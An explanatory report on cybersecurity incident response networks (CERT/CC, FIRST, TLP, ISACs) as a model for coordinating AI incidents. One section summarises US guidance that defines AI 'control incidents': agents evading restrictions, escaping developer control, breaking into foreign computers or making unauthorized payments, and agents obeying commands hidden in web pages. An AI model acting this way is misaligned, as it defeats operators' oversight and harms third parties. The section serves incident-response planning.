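# Cybersecurity emergency response networks as a model for AI incident coordination

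## What incident response teams do and how the system grew

A computer security incident response team receives reports of computer security incidents, helps contain them and warns others who may be at risk. Teams call themselves either CERTs (computer emergency response teams) or CSIRTs (computer security incident response teams). The work is the same, but many chose CSIRT because Carnegie Mellon University holds a trademark on CERT. By 2025, more than 800 teams had ties to FIRST, the worldwide membership association for such teams, according to *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026* (2026), a white paper by AUSCERT, one of the oldest teams. Governments, universities, banks and software companies run the teams, which pass warnings and requests to one another across borders without a central authority directing them. In October 2026 three US agencies drew on the field's methods when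 they wrote guidance for incidents that AI agents cause.

### The Morris worm and the first team

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm began spreading across the Internet, then a network of about 60,000 computers that served mainly researchers. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Robert Morris, a graduate student, had meant this one as a harmless experiment, according to Slayton and Clarke's history of incident response, *Trusting Infrastructure* (2020). It got in through flaws in two common Unix programs, easily guessed passwords, and a convenience setting that let users move between "trusted" machines without a password. It deleted nothing, but it ran so many copies of itself that computers slowed drastically.

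No organization was responsible for counting the infected machines. The figure of 6,000, which appeared in press reports and is still repeated, rests on weak evidence. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traced it to an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected, which someone then extrapolated to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who polled users estimated 1,000 to 3,000.

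Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities, many of whom already knew one another, quickly analyzed the worm and removed it from most sites by Friday evening, two days after it appeared. But communication went badly. GAO found that users did not know whom to tell. Many sites cut their network connections, which kept out both the worm and news of the fixes that Berkeley was posting online. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting instructions and had no Unix specialist on site to choose between them. One warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, according to the chronology in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). People on the phone sometimes wondered whether the caller was really from MIT, and whether a supposed fix was another virus.

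According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), Craig Fields of DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that sponsored the Internet, ran into Larry Druffel, the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, on 14 November, and the two agreed to start a response team there. The Pentagon announced the team, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), on 6 December, and the first call came in that night. By the end of the week its manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time. Some of the early staff had no background in security. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, joined to help with the phones and later became a leader in setting up teams elsewhere.

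DARPA (1988) explained in its announcement that no single organization could keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone, because so many kinds of machine and network were in use. The center therefore relied on outside specialists, and by mid-1989 it had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call. It had "no authority", in GAO's words, and could only make recommendations. GAO wanted more than this and asked the White House science office to coordinate a federal group that would set security policy for the whole Internet. The teams created over the next decade followed the Pittsburgh center's model.

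### How the teams multiplied

CERT/CC had a practical reason to help other countries, because people abroad were breaking into American computers. When two hackers in Denmark tried to break into NASA machines, NASA alerted both CERT/CC and the computing center that ran the Danish academic network. The center found the hackers with help from CERT/CC and the Danish police, and the network got its own response team in the summer of 1991.

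In 1992, hackers were using computers at three Australian universities to attack US and European government sites, which put NASA's subsidy for Australia's network link at risk. The Australian government turned down the universities' request for funding, so in March 1993 they opened a response team with little money, and it became AUSCERT. Japan and Korea set up teams in 1996, modeled on the one in Pittsburgh. By September 1996, 23 of FIRST's 59 members were commercial teams, according to Slayton and Clarke.

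AUSCERT sorts today's teams mainly by who hosts them and who funds them. The table adds product teams. Cybil Portal's *Team Types Within the Context of Services Frameworks* describes a project in which volunteers from the response community treat these as a separate type. Many teams fit more than one row.

| Kind of team | Whom it serves | Who usually pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | A country's organizations, and foreign teams that need a contact there | Government | JPCERT/CC (Japan) |
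| Sector | Firms in one industry | The industry | Nordic Financial CERT |
| Academic | Universities and research networks | Institutions and grants | DFN-CERT (Germany) |
| Company | The company itself, sometimes its clients | The company | IBM X-Force Incident Response |
| Product | Users of the products that a company makes | The maker | Cisco's product security team |
| Member-based | Organizations that subscribe | Members' fees | AUSCERT |

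National CERTs matter most when incidents cross borders, and they vary a good deal. Morgus, Skierka and colleagues (2015), in *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response*, found 89 countries with such a team on CERT/CC's list and 102 on the list of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Some teams sat in interior or defense ministries, and others were outside government. When British officials planned theirs, they identified 47 possible functions and gave priority to four. Most national teams advise and coordinate, but a few can do more. Finland's, for example, could order telecommunications companies to take corrective action. According to two scholars whom Morgus and colleagues cite, the one feature all national teams may share is that each is an authorized contact for technical issues.

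### Vulnerabilities, indicators and incidents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a system that an attacker can use. In 1988, fingerd, a small Unix program that let people look up other users, had a vulnerability that would have existed even if Morris had never written his worm. An incident is an event in which harm or unauthorized access occurs or is imminent, such as the worm's arrival on a machine at Berkeley.

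An indicator is a technical trace that others can search for. When MIT's programmers decoded the worm, they found the address of a Berkeley computer to which it was supposed to send messages. An administrator anywhere could in principle have looked for traffic to that address to learn whether the worm had got in. Indicators are easy to share because they are short and reveal little about the victim. But Morgus and colleagues point out that a list of them often lacks the context a recipient needs, such as who is attacking and whether the recipient's own systems are exposed.

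A CVE identifier is a public reference number for one vulnerability, assigned under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program. Each identifier contains a year and a serial number. For instance, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, a component that many programs use to record their activity. The identifier doesn't indicate how dangerous the flaw is, but it lets a software maker in one country and a response team in another confirm that they mean the same flaw. Early responders lacked common reference points. When the WANK worm hit computers around the world in 1989, people at different sites analyzed it separately, made small errors, and didn't realize they were all looking at the same worm.

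### An ordinary cross-border case

Suppose criminals have broken into a hospital's network and plan to encrypt its files for ransom. They run the operation from a rented server in a second country and have other victims in a third.

The first to detect an intrusion may well be an outsider. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warns organizations about ransomware intruders before they start encrypting data. The program depends on tips from researchers, companies and anyone else who spots early signs, according to CISA's *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic*.

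The researcher, or the hospital, then reports to the hospital's national CERT. Staff there record the report, check it, judge its urgency, and study the logs, malicious files and network addresses to extract indicators. Brazil's national team, CERT.br (2019), names much the same tasks in a presentation of FIRST's standard list of services. They range from accepting reports and analyzing incidents to mitigation, recovery and coordination.

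The national CERT then writes to its counterpart in the country where the server is located. It gives the server's address and the relevant times, and asks the foreign team to have the hosting company disconnect the server and keep the records. The foreign team may do so at once, ask for more evidence, or decline.

Meanwhile, the national CERT sends the addresses of the other apparent victims to the team in the third country, which is more likely to know whom to call. CISA likewise goes through foreign CERTs when a tip concerns a company outside the United States. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency issued more than 1,200 of these early warnings in 2023 and shared 294 alerts with 27 partner countries. The total since late 2022 later passed 4,300, according to SANS, a security training organization, which also relayed an estimate that the warnings might have prevented $9 billion in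 damage. That estimate is a guess about attacks that did not happen, but the number of warnings is solid evidence that the chain works.

Whoever controls the affected machines has to contain the incident. The hospital disconnects infected computers and changes passwords, and the hosting company cuts off the server. In *The history of CERTs* (2020), New Zealand's national team, CERT NZ, says it advises victims on what they can do themselves and works with hosting companies and domain registrars on the rest. Any arrests are up to the police. A response team may gather evidence and testify in court, but it does not run criminal investigations or file charges, according to Jokić's *Introduction to Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (2023).

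Repair means fixing the flaw that let the intruders in. The software's maker has to write a patch and the computer's owner has to install it, and either can fail to do so. In late 1988, weeks after the worm, intruders used a flaw in a Unix file-transfer program to enter several sites. Berkeley had sent out a fix in October. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory applied it where it could, but also had machines from another vendor that had not issued a fix. Mitre, a research organization, had patched many of its computers but missed the one the intruders found.

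In the review, those involved compare what they saw and change their procedures. In an early example, more than 75 researchers and administrators met on 8 November 1988 to go over the worm hour by hour. Their first recommendation was to set up a coordination center.

A team can receive and analyze reports, warn its constituents and ask others for help on its own initiative. It can contain incidents and repair systems only on networks it runs, as the US national team did for federal agencies when Morgus and colleagues wrote. It has to ask others to act on a server abroad, provide a missing patch or make an arrest.

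### Why nobody is in command

People in the field call the system decentralized because no organization can order teams in different countries to act. Some national CERTs have legal powers, and AUSCERT notes that they can often compel regulated industries to report incidents. Those powers apply only within each CERT's own country. FIRST admits members but does not give them orders.

In March 1999 the Melissa virus spread around the world faster than any virus before it, and CERT/CC took calls from the Netherlands, Singapore, Qatar and elsewhere. FIRST took almost four days to compile its members' reports into a global summary. Moira West-Brown and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, two leaders in the field, used the episode to argue for a worldwide response infrastructure. They did not propose a single organization to run it, because they thought any one body was unlikely to win every nation's trust.

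Europe had already tried a modest form of central coordination with EuroCERT, a pilot project that ran from 1997 to 1999. It was meant to route messages between national teams and build an overall picture. Some teams found it too "top-down" and felt it competed with their own work. Others disagreed about whether it should handle incidents or only forward mail. It closed as its funding was running out, and the teams concluded that their needs differed too much for a permanent center. A global coordinator with the power to command teams looks unlikely when teams on one continent, many of them in the same academic community, could not agree on a coordinator.

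AUSCERT describes several problems with this arrangement: organizations may receive conflicting guidance, they may lose time reporting the same event through several channels, and teams differ greatly in what they can do.

### When an AI system is the source

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, applies the vocabulary of incident response to AI. It defines an "SI control incident", using "super intelligence" (SI) as its term for AI. Such an incident occurs when one or more AI agents (systems that can act on their own toward a goal) take significant actions without instruction and so breach the limits their operator set. Those limits may define the task or preserve human oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit.

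An agent acts "without instruction" only if neither its operator nor an attacker instructed it. If an agent obeys commands that someone hid in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, and not as the primary cause of a control incident. An event can qualify as a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the developer, such as when an agent exceeds its limits entirely within the developer's test environment.

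A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If engineers found that an agent had access for weeks to a password it should not have had, but never used it, that might count as a near miss.

The agencies classify an event as a cybersecurity incident when a computer system or its information is the target, and as a control incident when the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers unprompted. An unauthorized payment by an agent is a control incident, but it may involve no attack on a computer. The US legal definition of a cybersecurity incident also covers violations of security policies, so an agent that evades its restrictions inside its developer's own network could also count as both. Imminent threats count as incidents under the same definition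 but can be classed as near misses under the AI guidance, so counts of the two kinds of incident are not directly comparable.

AI planners have good reason to borrow from the cybersecurity response system. The three agencies state that their ten voluntary practices build on existing cybersecurity ones. An agent that escapes its developer's control may break into computers in another country, and their owner is likely to call a response team before an AI company. Expertise in how these agents behave is scattered among private firms, much as knowledge of Unix was scattered among universities in 1988, and no authority covers all of the firms. Response teams have worked under such conditions for almost four decades. They are a weaker model for cases where an agent's uninstructed action does not involve computer security, because CERTs have little experience with unauthorized payments or misused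 physical equipment.

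## How FIRST members build trust and limit what is passed on

A response team that asks a foreign team for help usually has to reveal something sensitive, such as the victim's name or the flaw that let the intruders in. The foreign team has to judge whether the request is genuine. No authority oversees both teams, so each needs its own reasons to trust the other. FIRST provides some of those reasons by vetting its members. It also publishes the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that senders use to show how widely recipients may share a message.

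### From the WANK worm to FIRST

CERT/CC held its first workshop for incident responders in the summer of 1989. Seventy-nine people registered, from companies such as IBM and AT&T as well as military, intelligence and research organizations. In October, the WANK worm (Worms Against Nuclear Killers) spread through computers that used DECnet, a networking system separate from the Internet. There was confusion over whether different sites had the same worm, and responders concluded that they would have moved faster with a way to share findings among people they trusted, according to Slayton and Clarke. FIRST adds, in an account of its origins, that each team had its own funding and reporting rules, and that differences in language and time zone made it harder for teams to work together.

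In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams set up a "CERT System" to coordinate better. Nine of the eleven were US government agencies, and the only foreign member was the French part of a space physics network. The name seemed to imply a system centered on Pittsburgh, so in 1992 the members changed it to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. The forum was slow to become international, and in March 1993 only five of its 21 teams came from outside the United States, all of them European.

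### How a team gets in

To join FIRST, a candidate originally needed a nomination from an existing member and approval from two-thirds of the steering committee. The current process has 15 steps and takes about seven months (FIRST, 2023).

The candidate must find two full members to sponsor it before its application can proceed. The main sponsor should come from outside the candidate's parent organization. FIRST suggests approaching teams that the candidate has worked with or that share its region or industry.

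Next, the candidate rates itself on a standard checklist of how a response team should be organized. Eleven items are compulsory, including a mandate from management, a clear definition of whom the team serves, at least three staff (who can be part-time) and a procedure for handling confidential reports.

The main sponsor reviews these ratings and makes a site visit, which takes about a day. The sponsor examines the candidate's premises, systems and procedures, and must judge whether the team will be an asset to the community. FIRST also encourages sponsors to look at locks, access controls and network security, but sets no absolute standard, because what is reasonable for a bank may not be for a university. The visit can be by video but not by audio alone. Video visits make joining cheaper for remote teams but probably weaken the check, because the candidate chooses what the camera shows.

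Both sponsors then write letters of support. FIRST's template has them state that they have met the candidate, worked with it and trust it to contribute. The secretariat checks the paperwork, a membership committee reviews it, and all member teams get about two weeks to comment. If a member objects, the application goes back to the candidate and its sponsors. If they can't resolve the objection, FIRST rejects the application, though the team can reapply once its situation has changed. Finally, the board votes. Full members pay $2,800 a year, rising to $3,000 in 2027, according to FIRST.

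Joining FIRST once required exchanging encryption keys. Early responders worried that intruders would read their e-mail, but US law restricted the export of encryption technology, so they turned to Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), whose source code had circulated widely. Each PGP user has a private key, which they keep secret, and a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to them and check their signature. But anyone can create a key in someone else's name, so users sign the keys they have verified.

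FIRST held a key-signing party at its 1996 conference, and by 1998 applicants had to supply a public key. FIRST's *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process*, an older set of rules, required sponsors to sign two keys, one for the team and one for its representative. A member could then rely on a message from a team it had never met, because a team it knew had vouched for the key. FIRST now lists keys as optional, but sponsors still have to discuss the use of keys with the candidate.

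According to a FIRST presentation (2017), a new member gets mailing lists, chat channels, a directory of contacts at other teams, and a shared platform for machine-readable descriptions of incidents. FIRST also maintains CVSS and EPSS, two systems for scoring software flaws.

FIRST had 59 members in 1996 and 387 around 2017. By the start of 2026 it had more than 820 in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). In its annual report for 2025, FIRST counts over 834 teams in 113 countries, up 8% in a year. FIRST's 2027 conference page advertises more than 900 teams, but that is a round number in promotional material.

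### The Traffic Light Protocol

Responders had used traffic-light labels informally for over a decade before FIRST published a standard in 2016. Version 2.0 followed in August 2022, according to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022). FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, including AMBER, which has a stricter variant.

| Label | Who may receive the information | When a sender might use it |
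|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who got it from the sender, such as those at a meeting | Acting on it would put someone's privacy, reputation or operations at significant risk |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | As for AMBER, when the sender wants to exclude clients |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organization and its clients who need to know | Recipients need support to act on it, but wider release carries risks |
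| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | It would make other defenders more aware of a threat |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | There is little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

"Clients" are those who receive cybersecurity services from an organization. A national CERT's clients include all the organizations it serves. If the sender does not define "community", recipients should take it to mean people who work in cybersecurity. The sender can also add restrictions.

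A sender often starts with a narrow label and widens it later. In an invented example, a bank discovers that intruders got in through an unknown flaw in its remote-access software. The bank phones its national CERT and labels the conversation RED, so the two analysts on the call can't repeat it even to their colleagues. This protects the bank, but other organizations can't defend themselves yet.

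The analysts ask for permission to share more widely. The bank agrees to send them the intruders' network addresses under AMBER, without naming itself. The national CERT can then brief its staff and warn the hospitals and power companies it serves, if they need to know. In its guide, CISA advises the CERT to change the label to AMBER+STRICT when it warns them, because the bank has authorized only the CERT to inform clients. Otherwise a hospital could send the warning to its own clients, who could send it to theirs, and AMBER would soon allow almost as much sharing as GREEN.

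Suppose one of the hospitals pays a contractor to run its network defenses. The hospital can block the addresses itself, but under CISA's guidance it needs the bank's permission before it forwards the warning to the contractor. The bank could have avoided this delay by stating in the warning that recipients could inform their security providers. The permission requirement is a weakness because organizations with little security expertise are the most likely to depend on contractors.

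A week later other victims appear, and the bank agrees to change the label to GREEN. The national CERT posts the warning to FIRST's mailing list, and members discuss it with their peers but keep it off their websites. Once the software's maker has released a patch, the bank agrees to change the label to CLEAR, and the CERT publishes an advisory. The CERT can tighten the label on its own, but it needs the bank's consent each time it wants to reach more people.

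### Why people respect the labels

According to CISA's guide, TLP labels are not legally binding and do not override legal obligations. A public agency might therefore have to release even a RED document under a freedom of information law. FIRST's standard contains no penalties and makes senders responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the labels and can follow them. FIRST strongly recommends TLP to its members but does not require them to support it.

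Recipients comply mainly because they want to keep receiving information. If a team leaked the bank's name, the bank and anyone who heard about the leak would probably stop confiding in that team. The leak would also embarrass the sponsors who had vouched for the team. FIRST can revoke a membership, but its best-known suspensions resulted from sanctions and export controls, not leaks.

This kind of enforcement works best when people deal with one another repeatedly and can tell who broke a confidence. That is realistic for a three-person RED call, but much less so for a GREEN message sent to hundreds of teams. Senders who understand this will assume that a GREEN message is likely to leak eventually. A speaker who forgets to give a label can also release information by mistake, because CISA tells listeners to assume that they can repeat unlabeled information to anyone.

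### Much of the trust stayed regional

As FIRST grew, its members could no longer all know one another, and a task force warned in 1997 that maintaining trust would be a major challenge. Slayton and Clarke studied how responders dealt with this problem up to about 2006, using oral histories with 17 early leaders from the United States, Europe and Asia, along with archived web pages, meeting minutes and papers the responders had kept. They found that responders tried to replace personal trust with a worldwide infrastructure of standards, accreditation and shared software, but much of what they built remained regional.

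In 1998 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the Internet, published a document on what people should expect from a response team. It recommended that every team make public whom it serves, what authority it has and how to contact it securely. Other responders could agree with these recommendations without knowing whether a particular team would follow them.

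About a week after EuroCERT closed in September 1999, several European teams met in Amsterdam and agreed that they needed a way to vouch for newcomers. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski and Don Stikvoort, who had helped start the German and Dutch academic teams, designed a service called Trusted Introducer, which opened in September 2000. It lists teams that others acknowledge as legitimate and accredits teams that pay to have their compliance with good practice checked. By 2006 it had listed 92 teams and accredited 48.

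In the month Trusted Introducer opened, the European teams also formed TF-CSIRT, a task force that meets three times a year. It shares experience and vets teams, but the teams handle incidents themselves. To be listed today, a team needs two accredited or certified sponsors and the support of the full members in a vote. TF-CSIRT says that listing is free and takes four to five weeks once the team has its sponsors. This is much quicker than joining FIRST, but a listed team gets fewer benefits. TF-CSIRT's *Membership Opportunities* reserves votes, restricted meetings and restricted information for full members, who pay a set-up fee and an annual fee.

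Even Stikvoort saw accreditation as only a precondition for trust, which he thought people had to build in person. TRANSITS, the European training course for new responders, originally ran for two days. Participants wanted more time to get to know one another, so the organizers added a social event on the Friday night.

Fifteen teams from 12 Asia-Pacific economies founded APCERT in February 2003. Their incomes varied so widely that they decided not to charge fees, and Japan's JPCERT/CC in effect paid for accreditation. A team became a general member if the steering committee raised no objection within seven days, and could later seek full membership through sponsors. Unlike TF-CSIRT, APCERT helped during live incidents, partly because its members needed translations of one another's messages.

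APCERT's region also provides some of the best evidence that responders can cooperate when their countries are at odds. Hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese networks over historical grievances. Yet response teams and Internet providers from all three countries held a joint drill in 2004, a year before their governments agreed that the teams should cooperate.

Encryption and security advisories spread worldwide, but a common format for incident data was less successful. In 2000 a European group began work on IODEF, which was meant to let computers exchange incident reports automatically. So many people added options that teams could exchange data only after agreeing in detail on how to fill in the format, and different groups ended up with different versions. IODEF became an Internet standard in 2007, but most sharing was still slow and took place between teams that already trusted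 each other.

Slayton and Clarke's interviewees had built the system through their own friendships, so they may overrate personal ties, but the minutes and the trouble with IODEF also suggest that those ties mattered. Slayton and Clarke's account ends before most of FIRST's growth and before the sharing platforms that many teams now use, so it is weaker evidence about how much sharing depends on personal ties today.

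### Is FIRST a closed club?

A system that relies on members vouching for people they know can easily exclude outsiders. In *Finishing FIRST*, Bray collected complaints from security specialists after a string of damaging worms and viruses in the summer of 2003. Russ Cooper of the security company TruSecure called FIRST "more like an old boys' club" than an organization of response teams, though the programmers who stopped the Morris worm had used nearly the same phrase to praise themselves.

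People outside such circles tend to hear about dangers late. Chris van Breda, a consultant, told Bray that when Cisco found a serious flaw in its equipment, it notified its main customers first, and the rest of the world only on a Friday night. Cisco made that decision, not FIRST, but warnings passed through trusted contacts have the same drawback.

The sponsorship rule is hardest on new teams in countries with few FIRST members, since they have had little chance to work with members. The first South American teams joined in 2002 and the first African teams in 2010, two decades after FIRST's founding. In 2025 FIRST had members in 113 countries, which left at least 80 of the UN's 193 member states without a member team. Many of these are probably poor countries, where $3,000 a year plus travel to conferences is a lot for a small team.

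The number of FIRST teams more than doubled between 2017 and 2025, so the complaint that it grows slowly is weaker now. FIRST has also tried to make joining easier, and its staff can introduce candidates to possible sponsors. A fellowship program pays for up to four new teams with some national responsibility to take part each year, according to FIRST's 2017 presentation. At that rate, the program would take 20 years to reach 80 countries, even if every team stayed.

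FIRST's training reaches many more people. In 2025 FIRST held more than 40 training sessions in 40 countries, and a separate program supported another 41 workshops in 29 countries. In Africa, two regional liaisons, Eric Akumiah in Ghana and Lawrence Muchilwa in Kenya, reported supporting 1,210 professionals over two years and keeping in touch with at least 70 response teams. British development money supports their work. These figures do not measure how many of the teams later joined FIRST or handled incidents better. Still, training can help a team even if it does not join, and it lets trainers meet people they might later sponsor.

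Dropping the sponsorship requirement would let more teams in, but members would lose one of their main reasons to trust teams they don't know. Helping new teams find sponsors seems better, though two liaisons are few for a whole continent.

### How the members decide

FIRST's members elect its ten-person board, filling five seats each year. The June 2026 board includes directors from Cisco, Japan's JPCERT/CC and the Dominican Republic's national team.

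At the annual meeting in Denver that month, members voted to separate the roles of chief financial officer and treasurer and to rename "liaison members" as "individual members". A third proposed bylaw change, which would have cut the board from ten seats to nine and lengthened terms from two years to three, fell short of the required two-thirds majority (FIRST, 2026).

Carlos Alvarez, a board member, then ran an anonymous survey about how the board handles such changes. Respondents wanted a clearer explanation of the reasons, a written transition plan and more time before a vote. Only 55 people replied, less than 7% of the membership even if each came from a different team, so the survey is weak evidence of what most members think.

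A little over a third of the votes can therefore block any change to the bylaws, even the removal of a single board seat. This makes it hard for a government or company to take over FIRST, but also hard for FIRST to reform itself quickly. The threshold doesn't slow incident response, because members can warn one another without a vote.

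## Industry sharing centers and their track record

FIRST connects response teams, but many of the companies and public bodies that attackers target have no such team. They can instead join an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body through which organizations in one sector exchange warnings. Members often compete with one another, so a firm that reports an attack may be giving sensitive information to its rivals.

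The model dates from May 1998, when President Bill Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. Private firms owned most of it, so the directive encouraged them to create an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) to pool information about attacks, and left the design to them. They built a separate center for each industry. Banks opened the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999. State and local governments followed in the early 2000s with the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which began receiving federal money in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). Water utilities and research universities have their own centers, and Australia has one for critical infrastructure in general. In 2015 Congress passed a law to encourage sharing. A stopgap keeps the law's liability protections in force until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry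 groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). US officials also plan an ISAC for AI.

### How a warning passes through a center

FS-ISAC's members pay for it through annual fees. A firm's membership tier determines how many employees can use the sharing platform and whether automated feeds cost extra, according to FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*. US banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only critical warnings. Regulators can't enter the members' channels, except for authorized staff who need the information to protect their own systems. This restriction probably makes banks more candid, since a bank may not want its supervisor to read about its mistakes.

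Suppose criminals send a bank's employees emails that link to a fake login page. The bank can choose whether to report this to FS-ISAC. If it does, one of the bank's analysts enters the addresses of the sender and the page, and perhaps a note on how staff spotted the fraud. Software confirms who sent the report, extracts indicators such as the addresses, and checks them against earlier reports and commercial databases. FS-ISAC's analysts assess the report, and the center sends an alert that omits the bank's name unless the bank has agreed to be named. Members can also submit unpublished vulnerabilities, detection rules and lessons from past incidents. News from the public web doesn't count as a submission unless the member can link it to something that happened at its own firm.

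FS-ISAC uses the Traffic Light Protocol with two useful changes. It treats unlabeled information as AMBER, and it lets members pass AMBER warnings to contractors who are bound to confidentiality, so a small bank that outsources its defenses can share a warning with its contractor without asking permission. FS-ISAC needs the sender's explicit permission before it gives a report to a government agency. REN-ISAC (2023), the universities' center, tells members to remove its name and other members' names from anything they pass on. Even so, a well-informed reader may be able to guess the victim from details of the attack.

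Many indicators go straight from one computer to another:

- STIX is a standard format for describing threats, so that one organization's software can read another's indicators. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began developing it in 2012 and handed it to a standards consortium in 2015.
- TAXII is a set of rules for sending and requesting such data securely. A bank's server can use it to collect new indicators from FS-ISAC and load them into the bank's defenses without anyone retyping them.
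- MISP, originally the Malware Information Sharing Platform, is free software for storing indicators and exchanging them with chosen partners. FS-ISAC offers MISP collections alongside its STIX feed.

FS-ISAC closes automated accounts that nobody has used for 90 days, which suggests that some members sign up for feeds and then don't read them.

### Why members hold back

A bank that reports an attack to a sharing center does the work and risks exposure, while all the members benefit. This creates a free-rider problem, in which each member would rather use the others' reports than supply its own.

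In an invented example, ten banks each discover one attack a year. Each warning saves every bank $3,000, including the sender, which learns from the center's analysis. Sending a warning costs the bank $4,000 in staff time, plus an average of $6,000 in damage from customers or rivals finding out. The table shows one bank's yearly gain or loss.

| | The other nine share | The other nine stay silent |
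|---|---|---|
| The bank shares | $20,000 gain | $7,000 loss |
| The bank stays silent | $27,000 gain | $0 |

Each warning costs the bank that sends it $10,000 and is worth $30,000 to the group, so the banks all gain if they all share. But whatever the others do, each bank is $7,000 better off staying silent. If all ten stay silent for this reason, none of them gains.

Centers try to reduce the costs. If removing the sender's name cut the exposure cost to $1,000, sharing would still cost the bank $5,000 and return only $3,000, so anonymity alone would not persuade a selfish bank to share. If software also cut the cost of staff time to $1,000, the total would fall to $2,000, and even a selfish bank would share.

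Anonymity also prevents members from seeing who never contributes, so the peer pressure that works among FIRST's members is weaker here. FS-ISAC partly makes up for this by considering members' sharing activity when it fills seats on the committees that set its threat levels. The *Operating Rules v6.0* (2026) of Australia's CI-ISAC instead forbid members to use anything they learn through the center for competitive advantage, which should make exposure less damaging.

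MS-ISAC avoids much of the problem by collecting data automatically. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in June 2026 the center was drawing on about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors. A town that accepts a sensor contributes data every day without deciding each time whether to report.

Members who receive alerts but share none do less harm than the term "free-rider" implies, because sending an alert to one more reader takes almost no extra work and may stop an attack. The danger is that too few members contribute useful information.

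### Few contributors in the US government's program

Some of the best evidence on who contributes comes from audits of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free US government service launched in March 2016 and run by CISA. Federal agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners use it to exchange indicators, and in 2018 its participants included 13 foreign response teams.

Only 2 of 188 AIS participants shared indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018, according to the DHS inspector general's audit *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). The rest only received them. The table gives later figures from the inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The table's volumes include defensive measures, such as instructions for blocking an attack.

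| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

A single contributor can account for most of the volume. Volume collapsed in 2022 after one federal agency, which had shared about 9 million items, stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because a private security platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the items in the public feed and 83% of those in the federal feed. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. Many items are probably counted twice, because the totals add the feeds together and the platform put more than 4 million items into each of these two.

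The reported volumes are questionable for another reason. CISA reported that sharing grew by 162% between 2019 and 2020, but DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) explains that auditors couldn't confirm the increase. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases, and the records they supplied were incomplete and contradictory. The participant counts, which are more reliable, fell by 65% from 2020 to 2024.

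Auditors also asked participants about quality. In the 2020 audit, 11 of 17 said the indicators lacked the context they needed to choose a response. For the 2022 audit, the inspector general interviewed eight organizations and heard the same complaint, along with reports of false alarms about harmless addresses. For the 2025 audit, the office contacted 135 participants and only ten replied, all of them private. Those interviewed called AIS useful, but participants who replied are probably more engaged than those who did not. All three samples are small, though the complaint about context recurred several years later with different interviewees.

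Understaffing was part of the problem. In 2017 and 2018 nobody worked on AIS full-time, and the share of time its manager spent on the program fell from 50% to 20%. In 2022 CISA upgraded the system and began scoring indicators so that recipients could filter out doubtful ones. Participation fell further the next year, so the upgrade was evidently not enough to bring participants back.

The inspectors general of seven departments and agencies gave a more favorable assessment in the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). They concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024 and that agencies generally shared information on time. But they mainly checked whether agencies had followed the law, which is a lower standard than whether the indicators stopped attacks. They also noted that the Treasury and the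 Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not use AIS to receive indicators.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, which came to roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. The cost per user is lower because ISACs and security companies pass the data on to others. CISA officials told the auditors that recipients struggled less with the volume of indicators than with finding those relevant to their sector. AIS has no feeds for individual sectors, and some organizations prefer data already selected for their industry. This is a good reason to have sector centers as well as a national feed.

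### Why finance does better than water

FS-ISAC has more than 5,000 members in over 70 countries, according to Brandfetch, a website that profiles companies. It has its own intelligence office and holds regional threat calls twice a month. It also assigns two liaisons to CISA and two to a British government program for working with industry.

WaterISAC serves a sector with much weaker defenses. In *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* (Starks, 2026), the center's executive director, Tom Dobbins, said that control equipment exposed to the Internet, insecure connections through outside contractors and poor security habits at smaller utilities had pushed the center to share warnings faster.

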